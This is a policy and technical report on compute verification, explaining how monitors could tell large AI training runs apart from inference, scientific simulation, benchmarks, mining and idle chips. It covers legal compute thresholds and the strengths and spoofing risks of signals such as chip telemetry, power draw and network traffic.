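# Distinguishing large AI training runs from other workloads in compute verification

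## Why a monitor must tell training from other computing

Compute verification means checking what someone does with AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic behind modern AI systems. It is part of AI governance, the field that deals with rules for building and using AI. It relies on the fact that building the most capable models takes thousands of these chips for weeks or months, which is hard to hide. The operator runs the chips and may be an AI company, a cloud provider or a state. The verifier checks what the operator uses them for and may be a regulator or a rival government.

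The same chips can do many jobs. A cluster (a group of chips with fast links between them) can train a new model one week and run an old one to answer users' questions the next. It can also simulate the weather or mine cryptocurrency. Engineers call each such job, or class of jobs, a workload. Most of the limits under discussion apply only to training large models, so anyone enforcing them by monitoring chips has to distinguish that training from permitted work that may look much like it.

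### What the chips do

A language model is, at bottom, a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers and inference uses them.

Training goes in steps, and each step has four parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and obtain a prediction for every next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula, the loss, scores how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass the chips work from the loss back through the model and calculate, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved a little; the full set of these values is the gradient. Each chip has usually handled a different slice of the batch, so the chips then exchange their gradients and average them. Last comes the optimizer update, which in its simplest form is

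w_new = w_old − η × g

where w is a weight, g its averaged gradient and η a small number that sets the size of the move. Then the next batch begins. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described large-scale training as thousands or millions of such updates on hundreds or thousands of closely linked chips.

Inference does not update the model's weights, and it has two phases. In prefill, the chips read the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In decode, they produce the answer one token at a time and fetch the weights from memory again for each token, so they spend much of their time waiting for memory unless the operator processes many users' requests together.

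A backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). For a typical language model, the rule of thumb is two operations per weight per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, or 6 × 10^24 for 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token, so the finished model reaches the same total once it has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users.

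Some of these differences are visible from outside. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expected training to keep chips at a fairly constant level of activity while inference varies, and Shavit notes that inference needs far less communication between chips. The most direct sign of training would be chips overwriting the weights in memory, but Heim and colleagues listed that as something nobody could yet observe. The other signs are only tendencies, and the prefill stage of inference weakens one of them because it also keeps the arithmetic units busy. Some newer training methods also run large amounts of inference as part of training.

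### What the rules count

AI laws mostly use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers had to report any larger training run to the federal government, along with their cybersecurity and risk-management practices, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

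States then adopted the 10^26 threshold. California put it into SB 53, its September 2025 law on large AI developers, and New York's RAISE Act adopted California's language in March 2026, according to the Center for Data Innovation. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that Illinois followed with a law based on those two and was the first state to require third-party audits. The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and the European Commission can also designate individual models below it based on their capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. The American thresholds may still change, since a draft Senate bill would override the state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

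None of these laws forbids a large training run, but a developer above the compute threshold takes on duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. The compute count covers a model's whole history. Under SB 53, it includes pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Someone watching one cluster for a month does not know that total, though the developer does.

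ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the California law for offering no systematic way to verify compliance and for leaving enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A later Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), is more hopeful and describes SB 53 as trusting companies first while empowering public bodies to check their claims. Both reports concern what developers disclose. Neither SB 53 nor the laws modeled on it require sensors on chips, and a regulator does not need them as long as developers report honestly.

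A monitor needs to tell training from other computing once someone other than the developer has to report it. Heim and colleagues describe how Executive Order 14110 set out to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. A cloud provider does not normally see its customers' code or data, so it would have to work out from bills, power readings and network traffic whether a customer is training a model.

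### Treaties between rivals

Monitors most need to tell training from other computing when the parties do not trust each other at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for that situation. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards systems far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance. Smaller runs would face no requirements. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before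 training it, so the treaty limits operations, which can be counted.

People have good reasons to keep using the AI services they already have, so inference on existing models would stay legal, and monitors would have to distinguish it from training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous verification, and the monitoring there "starts with discerning" whether the chips are running old models or training new ones. The possible methods include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and limits on the speed of the links between chips. If none of these gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, so an unreliable monitor would force honest operators to shut down their data centres.

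The gaps between these thresholds are easier to grasp as computing time than as exponents. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations. The third column below scales that estimate to a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

| Rule | Line (training operations) | Time to reach it on 10,000 H100s | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10^26 | about 117 days | report to the federal government |
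| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | about 117 days | safety and transparency duties, most of them only for developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | about 12 days | regulatory scrutiny |
| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10^24 | about 28 hours | prohibited |
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10^22 | about 17 minutes | prior approval and monitoring |

Four months of serving a chatbot can take 10^26 operations, just as four months of training can, but the law applies only to training. Heim and colleagues recommend adding up the computing a customer uses, a method they call compute accounting, which gives an upper bound on the size of any single workload. This bound can show that a small customer stayed under a legal limit, but it can't show this for a customer whose total exceeds the limit. If the limit is 10^24 operations, a cluster of 10,000 chips can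 pass it in a little over a day, and a monitor then has to find out what kind of work the cluster did.

There are two serious objections to building a regime on this distinction. The first is that thresholds go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. To address this, they would also restrict research on algorithms, which is far more intrusive than monitoring chips.

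The other objection is that the treaty can safely permit inference only if existing models are not dangerous to run. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is more than a year old, and if it is wrong, a monitor that separated training from inference perfectly would still let the dangerous activity through. Scher and colleagues add that checking what a model does during inference is much harder than checking whether someone is creating a new one.

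### Reading the weights instead of the signals

Shavit's proposal, which predates all of the laws above, tries to enforce a rule on training without inferring anything from power or traffic. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. On a chip that only serves a finished model, the weights would be the same from one snapshot to the next. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. An inspector who later examines a sample of the chips can partly repeat the training to check that the transcript leads to the saved snapshots. Finally, governments track chips through the supply chain so that nobody can assemble an uncounted stock.

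Shavit wanted verifiers to be able to establish the size of a training run, what kind of data went into it, and how the resulting model scores on agreed tests. The data and scores matter because beneficial and harmful training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can produce material for a power station or a bomb, depending on how long it runs and in what configuration.

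This approach works only if the chips can be trusted. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible to refit or even to find. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip mechanisms since an estimate from the previous year, and thought that two to five more years of development remained. Until that work is done, a verifier must rely on signals that do not require trusting the chip, or on people on site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that signals such as power consumption would suffice against a determined state, though they thought temporary access to the operator's code would improve the odds.

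### Detection, identification and violation

Claims about monitors often run together three questions. Did anything happen? What kind of event was it? Did it break a rule?

If power readings from a data centre show 4,000 H100s working hard for five days without a break, a monitor knows the chips were in heavy use but not whether they were training a model, because a physics simulation might draw power in the same way. If the work was training, it took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations on the assumptions behind the table. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would prohibit a run of that size unless the coalition's technical body had granted an exception, which the draft allows for things like self-driving cars or medical technology. The same run would fall far below California's threshold and also below the European one. Half as many chips over the same five days would land between the treaty's two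 thresholds, where the run's legality would depend on whether inspectors had approved it, which no sensor can detect.

Anyone who specifies a monitor, or judges a claim that a method "detects training", should ask which of these questions the evidence bears on. Rahman and Tajdari address identification, which is whether a monitored chip is being used for training. Their classifier would give the same answer for a student's small experiment and for one chip's share of a run to build a frontier model. No monitor can settle the further question of whether the rule is worth enforcing. As Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rightly insist in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proving compliance with a limit on operations does not show that the limit reduces the risk.

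Arms control faced the same problem with underground nuclear tests. Seismographs far from the test site recorded the explosions, but they also record thousands of earthquakes every year, and the hard part was telling the two apart. The 1963 treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water did not ban underground tests. Scher and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of detecting them, though identifying them was at least as much of a problem. Seismologists did find discriminants, measurements whose values differ between explosions and earthquakes. Even a certain identification did not prove a violation, because the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed American and Soviet underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. The comparison with computing is imperfect because nobody arranges earthquakes to look like explosions, or the reverse, whereas the operator of a cluster chooses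 both the training run and the permitted work around it.

A monitor can err by flagging permitted work as prohibited (a false alarm) or by letting prohibited work pass (a miss). In Rahman and Tajdari's baseline test, the classifier recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. If a rule banned all training, applying that classifier to 1,000 training jobs and 1,000 other jobs would produce about 11 misses and 31 false alarms. Changing the classifier's alarm threshold can reduce one kind of error but increases the other. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms to reduce misses, while a cloud provider would accept more misses to reduce false alarms. Heim and colleagues, considering cloud providers, thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high when each false alarm could mean reporting an innocent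 customer to the government.

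## What counts as a training run, and what resembles one

Counting a monitor's misses and false alarms requires first deciding which workloads the rule prohibits. "Training a large model" is not specific enough, because developers build a model in several stages over many months, and the chips behave differently in each.

### The stages of building a model

Every rule on training is meant to cover pretraining. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail the pretraining of a model with 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,000 H100s. The formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the figure Meta reported. At the end of each training step, all the chips wait for the gradient exchange at the same time, so their power draw rises and falls together. Meta reported swings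 of tens of megawatts across the cluster.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own code. The chips run the same forward pass, backward pass and optimizer update as in pretraining, but for much less time. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 4% of the draft treaty's lower threshold. A rule based on size would not cover this job, but a ban on all training would.

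Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and an optimizer update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Generation takes about 80% of the running time, according to OpenRLHF's developers, who maintain an open-source library for reinforcement learning. Most of the chips in a run are therefore doing inference, and a monitor attached to one of them would record activity like that of a server answering prompts. The main difference from ordinary serving is that new weights keep arriving from the chips that perform the updates.

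A rule that left this stage out would miss much of what makes recent models capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, compares pretraining loss with scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. The figures here come from 机器之心's Chinese-language report on the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a pretraining loss of 0.904, and o3 had 0.902, but their index scores were 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through.

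Kaplan also expects that developers facing a cap on pretraining would apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models, and might move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage. The boundary between the stages would then depend on what the developer called them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour a cap on pretraining as part of a wider regime.

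Developers also run many experiments, most of them small training runs that test a change to the data or the algorithm. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that the final training runs of released models took only a minority of OpenAI's research computing that year. Sensor readings from an experiment resemble those from a training run that ended early, and few experiments would cross a threshold on their own. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a rule should still cover them, because if it only delays large runs, better algorithms pile up unused. Progress may then jump once someone approves the next run, and rivals could steal the algorithms in the meantime.

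The last case is inference whose output later becomes training data. A model may write worked solutions to thousands of mathematics problems, and a developer may train a new model on them months later in another building. The chips do the same calculation as they would when serving customers, and only the later use of the text differs. A recital to the EU AI Act nevertheless lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that make up a model's training compute, so some inference is training for the purposes of European law. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) makes the related point that the implications of inference growth for governance depend on whether the extra inference improves a model in use or feeds a training programme inside the lab.

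### When capable models fall below the line

The size of a run used to be a workable substitute for all these distinctions, because frontier training runs were so much larger than anything else that a high threshold picked them out. Kaplan's post undermines that assumption by disclosing that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes on the forum LessWrong (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

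According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might in the future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, even if nothing limited the pace of its internal research. Kaplan says this is because better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than additional operations have. Computing power still matters a great deal, but developers use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead of one large run.

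Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The disclosure is somewhat more credible because it invites regulation of Anthropic's own models.

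Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much the disclosure damaged compute verification. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verification, because small unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" is consistent with the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 and that newer algorithms would cut the requirement about threefold, to roughly 10^26. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and published loss curves. If they are right, the largest runs are still conspicuous but become less so each year.

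A monitor's task gets harder as the compute threshold drops. A run of 10^26 operations occupies 10,000 H100s for four months, and few permitted jobs are that large. A run of 10^25 needs a tenth as many chips for the same time, and many scientific and commercial jobs are that size. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would still cover the models that Kaplan describes, unless they used less than a hundredth of the American threshold, but far more permitted jobs would be large enough to be mistaken for training runs.

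*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a system that needs 10^26 training operations to answer in one pass, but might need only 10^24 if it can sample many answers or reason at length before it replies. Existing thresholds impose no requirements on the inference that makes up the difference.

### Inference only, or some training

If size is a poor boundary, a rule could prohibit training altogether and let operators run only approved models. Debate over this option sharpened in late 2026. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which aims to establish that the monitored chips only run permitted models, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed restrictions, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers training verification arguably harder technically,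 but it would let some training continue. AI 2040, a plan for an international slowdown, recommends starting with inference only and adding verified training later.

Inference-only rules make a monitor easier to specify because even a single optimizer update is a violation. The verifier need not estimate the size of a run, add up separate runs or decide whether a job is fine-tuning or pretraining. The verifier can also check the chips' output, since a known model should give a predictable answer to a known prompt.

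*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that any one of a few such checks would "probably make training given current algorithms infeasible". One is to wipe the memory of inference servers every few minutes, so that updated weights cannot reach them in time. Another is to recompute a share of the outputs, which limits how much hidden data can leave the servers. The paper estimates that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work under the constraints, but it calls this a guess and assumes no rapid AI-driven research. That assumption looks doubtful, since McCandlish expects AI to do more of the work of improving algorithms. The hardware is not ready either. When the engineering firm Amodo Design first tested a provable memory wipe, one rack took about 24 hours.

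Cryptography may eventually offer a cleaner check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a proof that a provider could attach to a response to show that a particular model produced it. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that none of the verification tools is ready to deploy. If so, a pause on training agreed today would probably mean the shutdown that the draft treaty reserves as a last resort.

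Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, but does not call it useless. There are at least two reasons to share that caution. First, a ban on all training would also stop small, useful training runs, such as those for fine-tuned medical models and many safety experiments, and the harm would grow with every month the ban lasted. Second, approved models could still do AI research by inference, the weakness already noted in the draft treaty, and this would add to the unused progress that worries Lifland.

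Whether an inference-only rule is better therefore depends on how long the pause must last. If it must last a few months, the rule seems worth the loss of small training runs because a verifier can state it in one sentence. If it must last years, it is hard to see how a rule could avoid deciding which training to allow, and the monitor would then have to measure the size of training runs again.

### Sorting computing by its purpose

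A third approach classifies computing by its purpose instead of separating training from inference. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their computing, publish the breakdown about every two weeks and let an outside auditor check it. The aim is to shrink the share used to make models more capable. They count any computing that improves capability as "capabilities", even if it also improves safety. This category includes training runs, experiments, data generation and the internal inference that supports them.

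The table lists the categories in their example of a company that does not slow down. The shares are illustrative, and the third column adds what a sensor on the chips would probably detect.

| Category | Example share | Sign at the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | a mixture of training and inference |
| Serving customers | 19% | inference |
| Customer inference that later feeds training | 2% | inference, identical to the row above |
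| Safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) | 4% | inference |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | a mixture of training and inference |
| Idle chips | 7% | low power |

In the example of a company that does slow down, capabilities work falls to 20% of compute and customers receive 51%. A sensor would detect hardly any of that shift as a change from prohibited to permitted work, because both include training and inference. The evidence has to come from logs. For every research job, these would record the owner, code, datasets and the other jobs it launched. For inference, they would record whether the output feeds into training.

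Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely and that there are many edge cases. They also argue that their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%. That would be a good result for a disclosure regime between companies that broadly cooperate. In the example above, though, customer inference that feeds training takes up only 2% of the fleet, so an audit with a 6% error could miss all of it.

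Chip-level monitoring thus suits both a ban on all training and a limit on large runs. Either rule also requires distinguishing prohibited training from permitted work that produces similar readings.

### How training itself looks on a meter

Training does not always run chips at full power. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York with public benchmark data for servers that hold eight H100s. Each server has a rated maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, but even computationally intensive training drew only about 76% of it, or 7.8 kilowatts. They also found that transformers, the design behind language models, have power fluctuations that older image-recognition networks lack.

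An earlier paper from the laboratory, *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024), reported that the node's power peaked at 8.4 kilowatts while its chips averaged 93.7% utilization. Power stayed below the rated maximum despite the high utilization because utilization, in the usual chip telemetry, is the share of time in which the chip runs any program. A chip can therefore score close to 100% while most of its arithmetic units wait for data. High utilization is thus weak evidence of training, and a power threshold near the rated maximum would miss the training that Brookhaven measured.

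Some of the literature rests on weaker evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for the language model BLOOM as an example of a distinctive, sustained power profile. That figure is based on an energy total calculated by multiplying chip-hours by the chips' rated power. It helps estimate how much energy BLOOM's training could have used, but it isn't evidence that the power draw was steady.

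### Inference serving

Serving models to customers (inference) is the most important workload to distinguish from training, because it runs on the same chips in the same buildings and would stay legal under nearly every proposal. The best public comparison is *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft study of whether a cloud provider could safely fit more servers under the same power limit. In production clusters, power draw peaked at 97% of provisioned power for training and 79% for inference. Power draw could also swing by 37.5% of provisioned power within two seconds during training, against 9% during inference. Prefill, which processes the prompt, pushed individual chips to their rated power or beyond, while decode, which generates the response, drew less. But thousands of users send requests at different moments, so the peaks on different servers seldom coincide. Patel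 and colleagues concluded that about 30% more servers would fit in an inference cluster with little loss of performance.

Two of these gaps look useful for identifying training, but the 97% and 79% figures both come from one company's clusters of an older chip, Nvidia's A100. They also can't be compared with Brookhaven's 76%, which is a share of a server's rated power, not of a cluster's power budget. The difference in power swings is more promising because it follows from how training works, with all the chips waiting for one another. But it will become less useful over time, as operators and chip makers have begun to smooth training's power swings to protect the electricity grid.

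Memory use distinguishes training from inference less well than their memory requirements suggest. Along with each weight, training commonly stores a gradient and two running averages used by the optimizer, so it needs several times the memory of the weights alone. But an inference server fills its remaining memory with cached data for the conversations in progress, so chips running either workload appear nearly full. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, reserves about 90% of a chip's memory by default when it starts.

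Communication and duration are more useful for telling training from inference. An inference server exchanges data within the small group of chips that share one copy of the model, whereas a training run exchanges data across the cluster. Inference for customers also rises and falls with the working day. The overlap comes from inference with no user waiting for the result, such as processing a backlog of documents overnight or the generation stage of reinforcement learning. A provider can queue such work and keep the chips busy around the clock.

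*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) provides finer data on a newer chip, the H100. The researchers recorded power every tenth of a second during standard benchmarks of training, fine-tuning and inference at a US national laboratory. They released the profiles, which others can use to test proposed ways to distinguish training from other workloads. The whole-facility curves come from a model that scales up these measurements, so they cannot replace meter readings from a real data centre with a mix of customers.

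### Scientific simulation

Climate and molecular simulations run in a repeating cycle, as training does. The chips calculate one step of simulated time, exchange results and begin the next step, thousands of times, periodically saving their state in case of failure. Ansari notes in a paper on hardware that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training by power. Rahman and Tajdari have since measured a false-alarm rate for a classifier that uses chip telemetry.

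*Analyzing Resource Utilization in an HPC System* (Li, Michelogiannakis et al., 2023) examined a month of jobs across Perlmutter, a scientific supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. About half of the jobs that used its A100 chips filled no more than a quarter of the chips' memory, which would set them apart from large training runs. A verifier would worry about the other half, which used more. The study dates from early in the machine's life, before AI work was as common in science as it is now, so the proportions may have changed.

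Other signs distinguish simulations from training more strongly. Simulations traditionally use 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16 bits or fewer, and an H100 is roughly 15 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit. In many simulations, each chip mostly exchanges data with the few that handle neighbouring regions of space, whereas training averages gradients across the whole cluster. Supercomputing centres also tend to cap a single job at a day or two, though a project can chain many jobs together and run for months. Simulations are harder to tell apart from training when scientists use low-precision arithmetic or train neural networks to replace part of the simulation. In the latter case, the project does contain a training run, usually a small one.

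### Benchmarks, acceptance tests and health checks

Operators test their machines with workloads chosen to strain every part at once. The best documented is Linpack, which solves a huge system of equations and is used to rank supercomputers on the Top500 list. On the November 2024 list, the American machine Frontier sustained 1.35 × 10^18 operations per second, about two-thirds of its theoretical peak, and drew 24.6 megawatts. Every chip was busy and communicating with the others, as in pretraining. Unlike pretraining, Linpack uses 64-bit numbers and a run ends within hours.

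MLPerf, the industry's standard AI benchmark, goes further, since half of it is training. In June 2024 Nvidia reported that 11,616 H100s had completed the benchmark based on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in 3.4 minutes. Sensor readings would look like pretraining, because the chips were doing pretraining, though for much less time than in a full run. Under the assumptions used earlier for H100s, the run took about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, a quarter of the draft treaty's lower threshold. A rule based on size would permit it without approval, but a rule that allowed only inference would ban it unless it made an exception.

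Acceptance tests, which a buyer runs before taking delivery of a new cluster, raise the same problem. Together AI, a cloud company, has published its test sequence for large clusters. Technicians check single chips, then the links between them, then the storage, and finally test the whole cluster by training a reference model. This last test is also real training, and a verifier may have only just begun to watch the cluster when it runs.

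Health checks continue through the cluster's life. Nvidia's diagnostic software has test levels that last from seconds to an hour or more, and the longer ones hold chips near full power and load their memory and links. Operators run these checks often because large clusters break down often. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days of Llama 3 pretraining, about one every 2.8 hours, and 47 of them were for planned maintenance. Testing and training therefore alternate on the same chips within a single day.

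No operator appears to have published power, memory or network readings for acceptance tests or routine maintenance on a cluster of thousands of AI chips. Public sources describe which tests exist and roughly how long some of them take, but not how often operators run them across a fleet or how closely the readings resemble those of a short training job. Nobody can responsibly quote a false-alarm rate for this work until operators record readings from it, and a verifier could reasonably make those records a condition of any agreement.

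### Mining, rendering and idle chips

Cryptocurrency mining on graphics chips resembles training in its long, flat power profile. Miners once filled warehouses with these chips and kept them at a steady load for months. They mainly mined Ethereum, which stopped rewarding mining in September 2022, while Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine. Ethereum mining constantly read random parts of a dataset of about five gigabytes, so memory speed limited how fast it ran. But each chip worked practically alone, without the heavy traffic between chips that training needs, and the dataset would fill only a small part of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

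Mining also provides an early commercial example of a chip maker identifying a workload from its behaviour. In February 2021 Nvidia announced that the software for its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half, so that more cards would reach gamers. A month later Nvidia mistakenly released a version without the restriction. The software only had to detect one well-known algorithm, which is a much narrower target than training in general.

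Rendering turns the description of a scene into the frames of a film. A studio can keep thousands of chips at high utilization for weeks, which again resembles training. But each frame is a separate job, so the chips exchange little data. The H100 also lacks the circuits that speed up ray tracing, the method studios use to calculate light, so large rendering jobs on AI clusters make little commercial sense. The makers of Blender, a free 3D program, publish a large collection of rendering speeds by chip, but it contains no power readings. Measurements of rendering on clusters of AI chips are scarce, and any claim that a monitor can rule out rendering rests mainly on the absence of network traffic.

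Idle chips look nothing like a training run. An H100 at rest draws roughly a tenth of its 700-watt rating. Dean and Larsen count as idle the spares kept ready to replace failed chips, machines under repair and new racks that have not started work. Their example share of 7% would be 7,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, and if put to work, that many could pass 10^24 operations in about 40 hours. A verifier therefore needs readings from chips reported as idle as well as from busy ones. Low power at one moment does not rule out training, because a training cluster also draws little power when a fault stops the run.

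## What can be measured, and who controls the reading

How reliably a monitor can distinguish training from similar workloads depends on who controls the instruments that take the readings. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two parties that a monitor may have to watch. A cloud customer who rents chips controls the programs on them but not the host computer, so the provider can take readings that the customer cannot alter. An operator that owns its data centre controls everything, including the software that reports the readings. A signal that is useful to a cloud provider may therefore be nearly worthless to a foreign inspector.

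The table goes from the chip outward.

| Signal | How often someone reads it | Cost to the operator's work | What it could expose | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | once a second | none measurable | how busy the chip is | the operator's software reports false values |
| Detailed profiling | for each small program on the chip | 1,200 to 5,300% extra running time | details of the operator's code | the operator's software reports false values |
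| Supply current | 200,000 to 10 million times a second in tests | none to the computation, but one probe per chip | possibly the model's design and users' text | the operator reshapes the work |
| Challenge computations | continuously or at random moments | slower work, or less free memory | how busy the chip is | another chip of the same type answers |
| Traffic between chips | continuously, for all traffic or a sample | unknown for devices in the data path | weights, training data and prompts | someone tampers with the tap |
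| Provider records | as the provider bills | none | who the customer is and how much it computes | the provider is itself the suspect |
| Building power | every few seconds in existing logs | none | overall activity on the site | batteries or other equipment smooth the load |

### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's driver comes with NVML, a software library for reading measurements from the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used it to read nine values once a second: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. Reading these values did not measurably slow the work, and every Nvidia chip since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides them. The values contain none of the operator's code, weights or data.

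Training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a constraint that no evader can remove. But telemetry gives energy per second, so a verifier who does not know how many tokens the chip has processed cannot calculate energy per token. One reading a second is also too slow to follow the steps of a large run, which last about a second each. A classifier therefore has to rely on slower patterns, such as memory use that rises early and then stays level.

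Profilers, which programmers use to find slow code, give finer readings by counting what happens inside each small program on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of WAVE, a monitoring system built on Nvidia's profiler, at 1,200 to 5,300%, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. That is too slow for a working cluster, although a verifier might use it on short samples. The H100 also has built-in counters for operations and for traffic between chips. Nvidia designed these for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option for on-chip metering against a hostile operator.

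All these readings pass through software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the operator could invent the values, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Better classifiers would not catch this, because the false readings would look exactly like permitted work.

Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only with added hardware protection. The monitor would have to read the counters through a path that the operator's software cannot alter. The chip would sign each reading with a key built into the hardware and include a fresh number from the verifier, to prevent substitution and replay. The chip would also have to verify the monitoring program when it starts, or the operator could install a version that labels everything as inference. Kimpson, Baker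 and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that neither the protected reading path nor the verified monitoring firmware exists yet.

There are reasons to doubt that chip makers will supply on-chip verification features soon. Baker and colleagues call the record of security features in chips mixed at best, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip has shipped. Nvidia shipped roughly four million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues also argue, however, that on-chip features would offer the clearest view of what a chip does, since every other method has to infer it from outside. This seems a good reason to fund the research, but not to make an agreement depend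 on its success.

### The current that feeds the chip

A verifier can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field around a cable, onto the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million samples a second.

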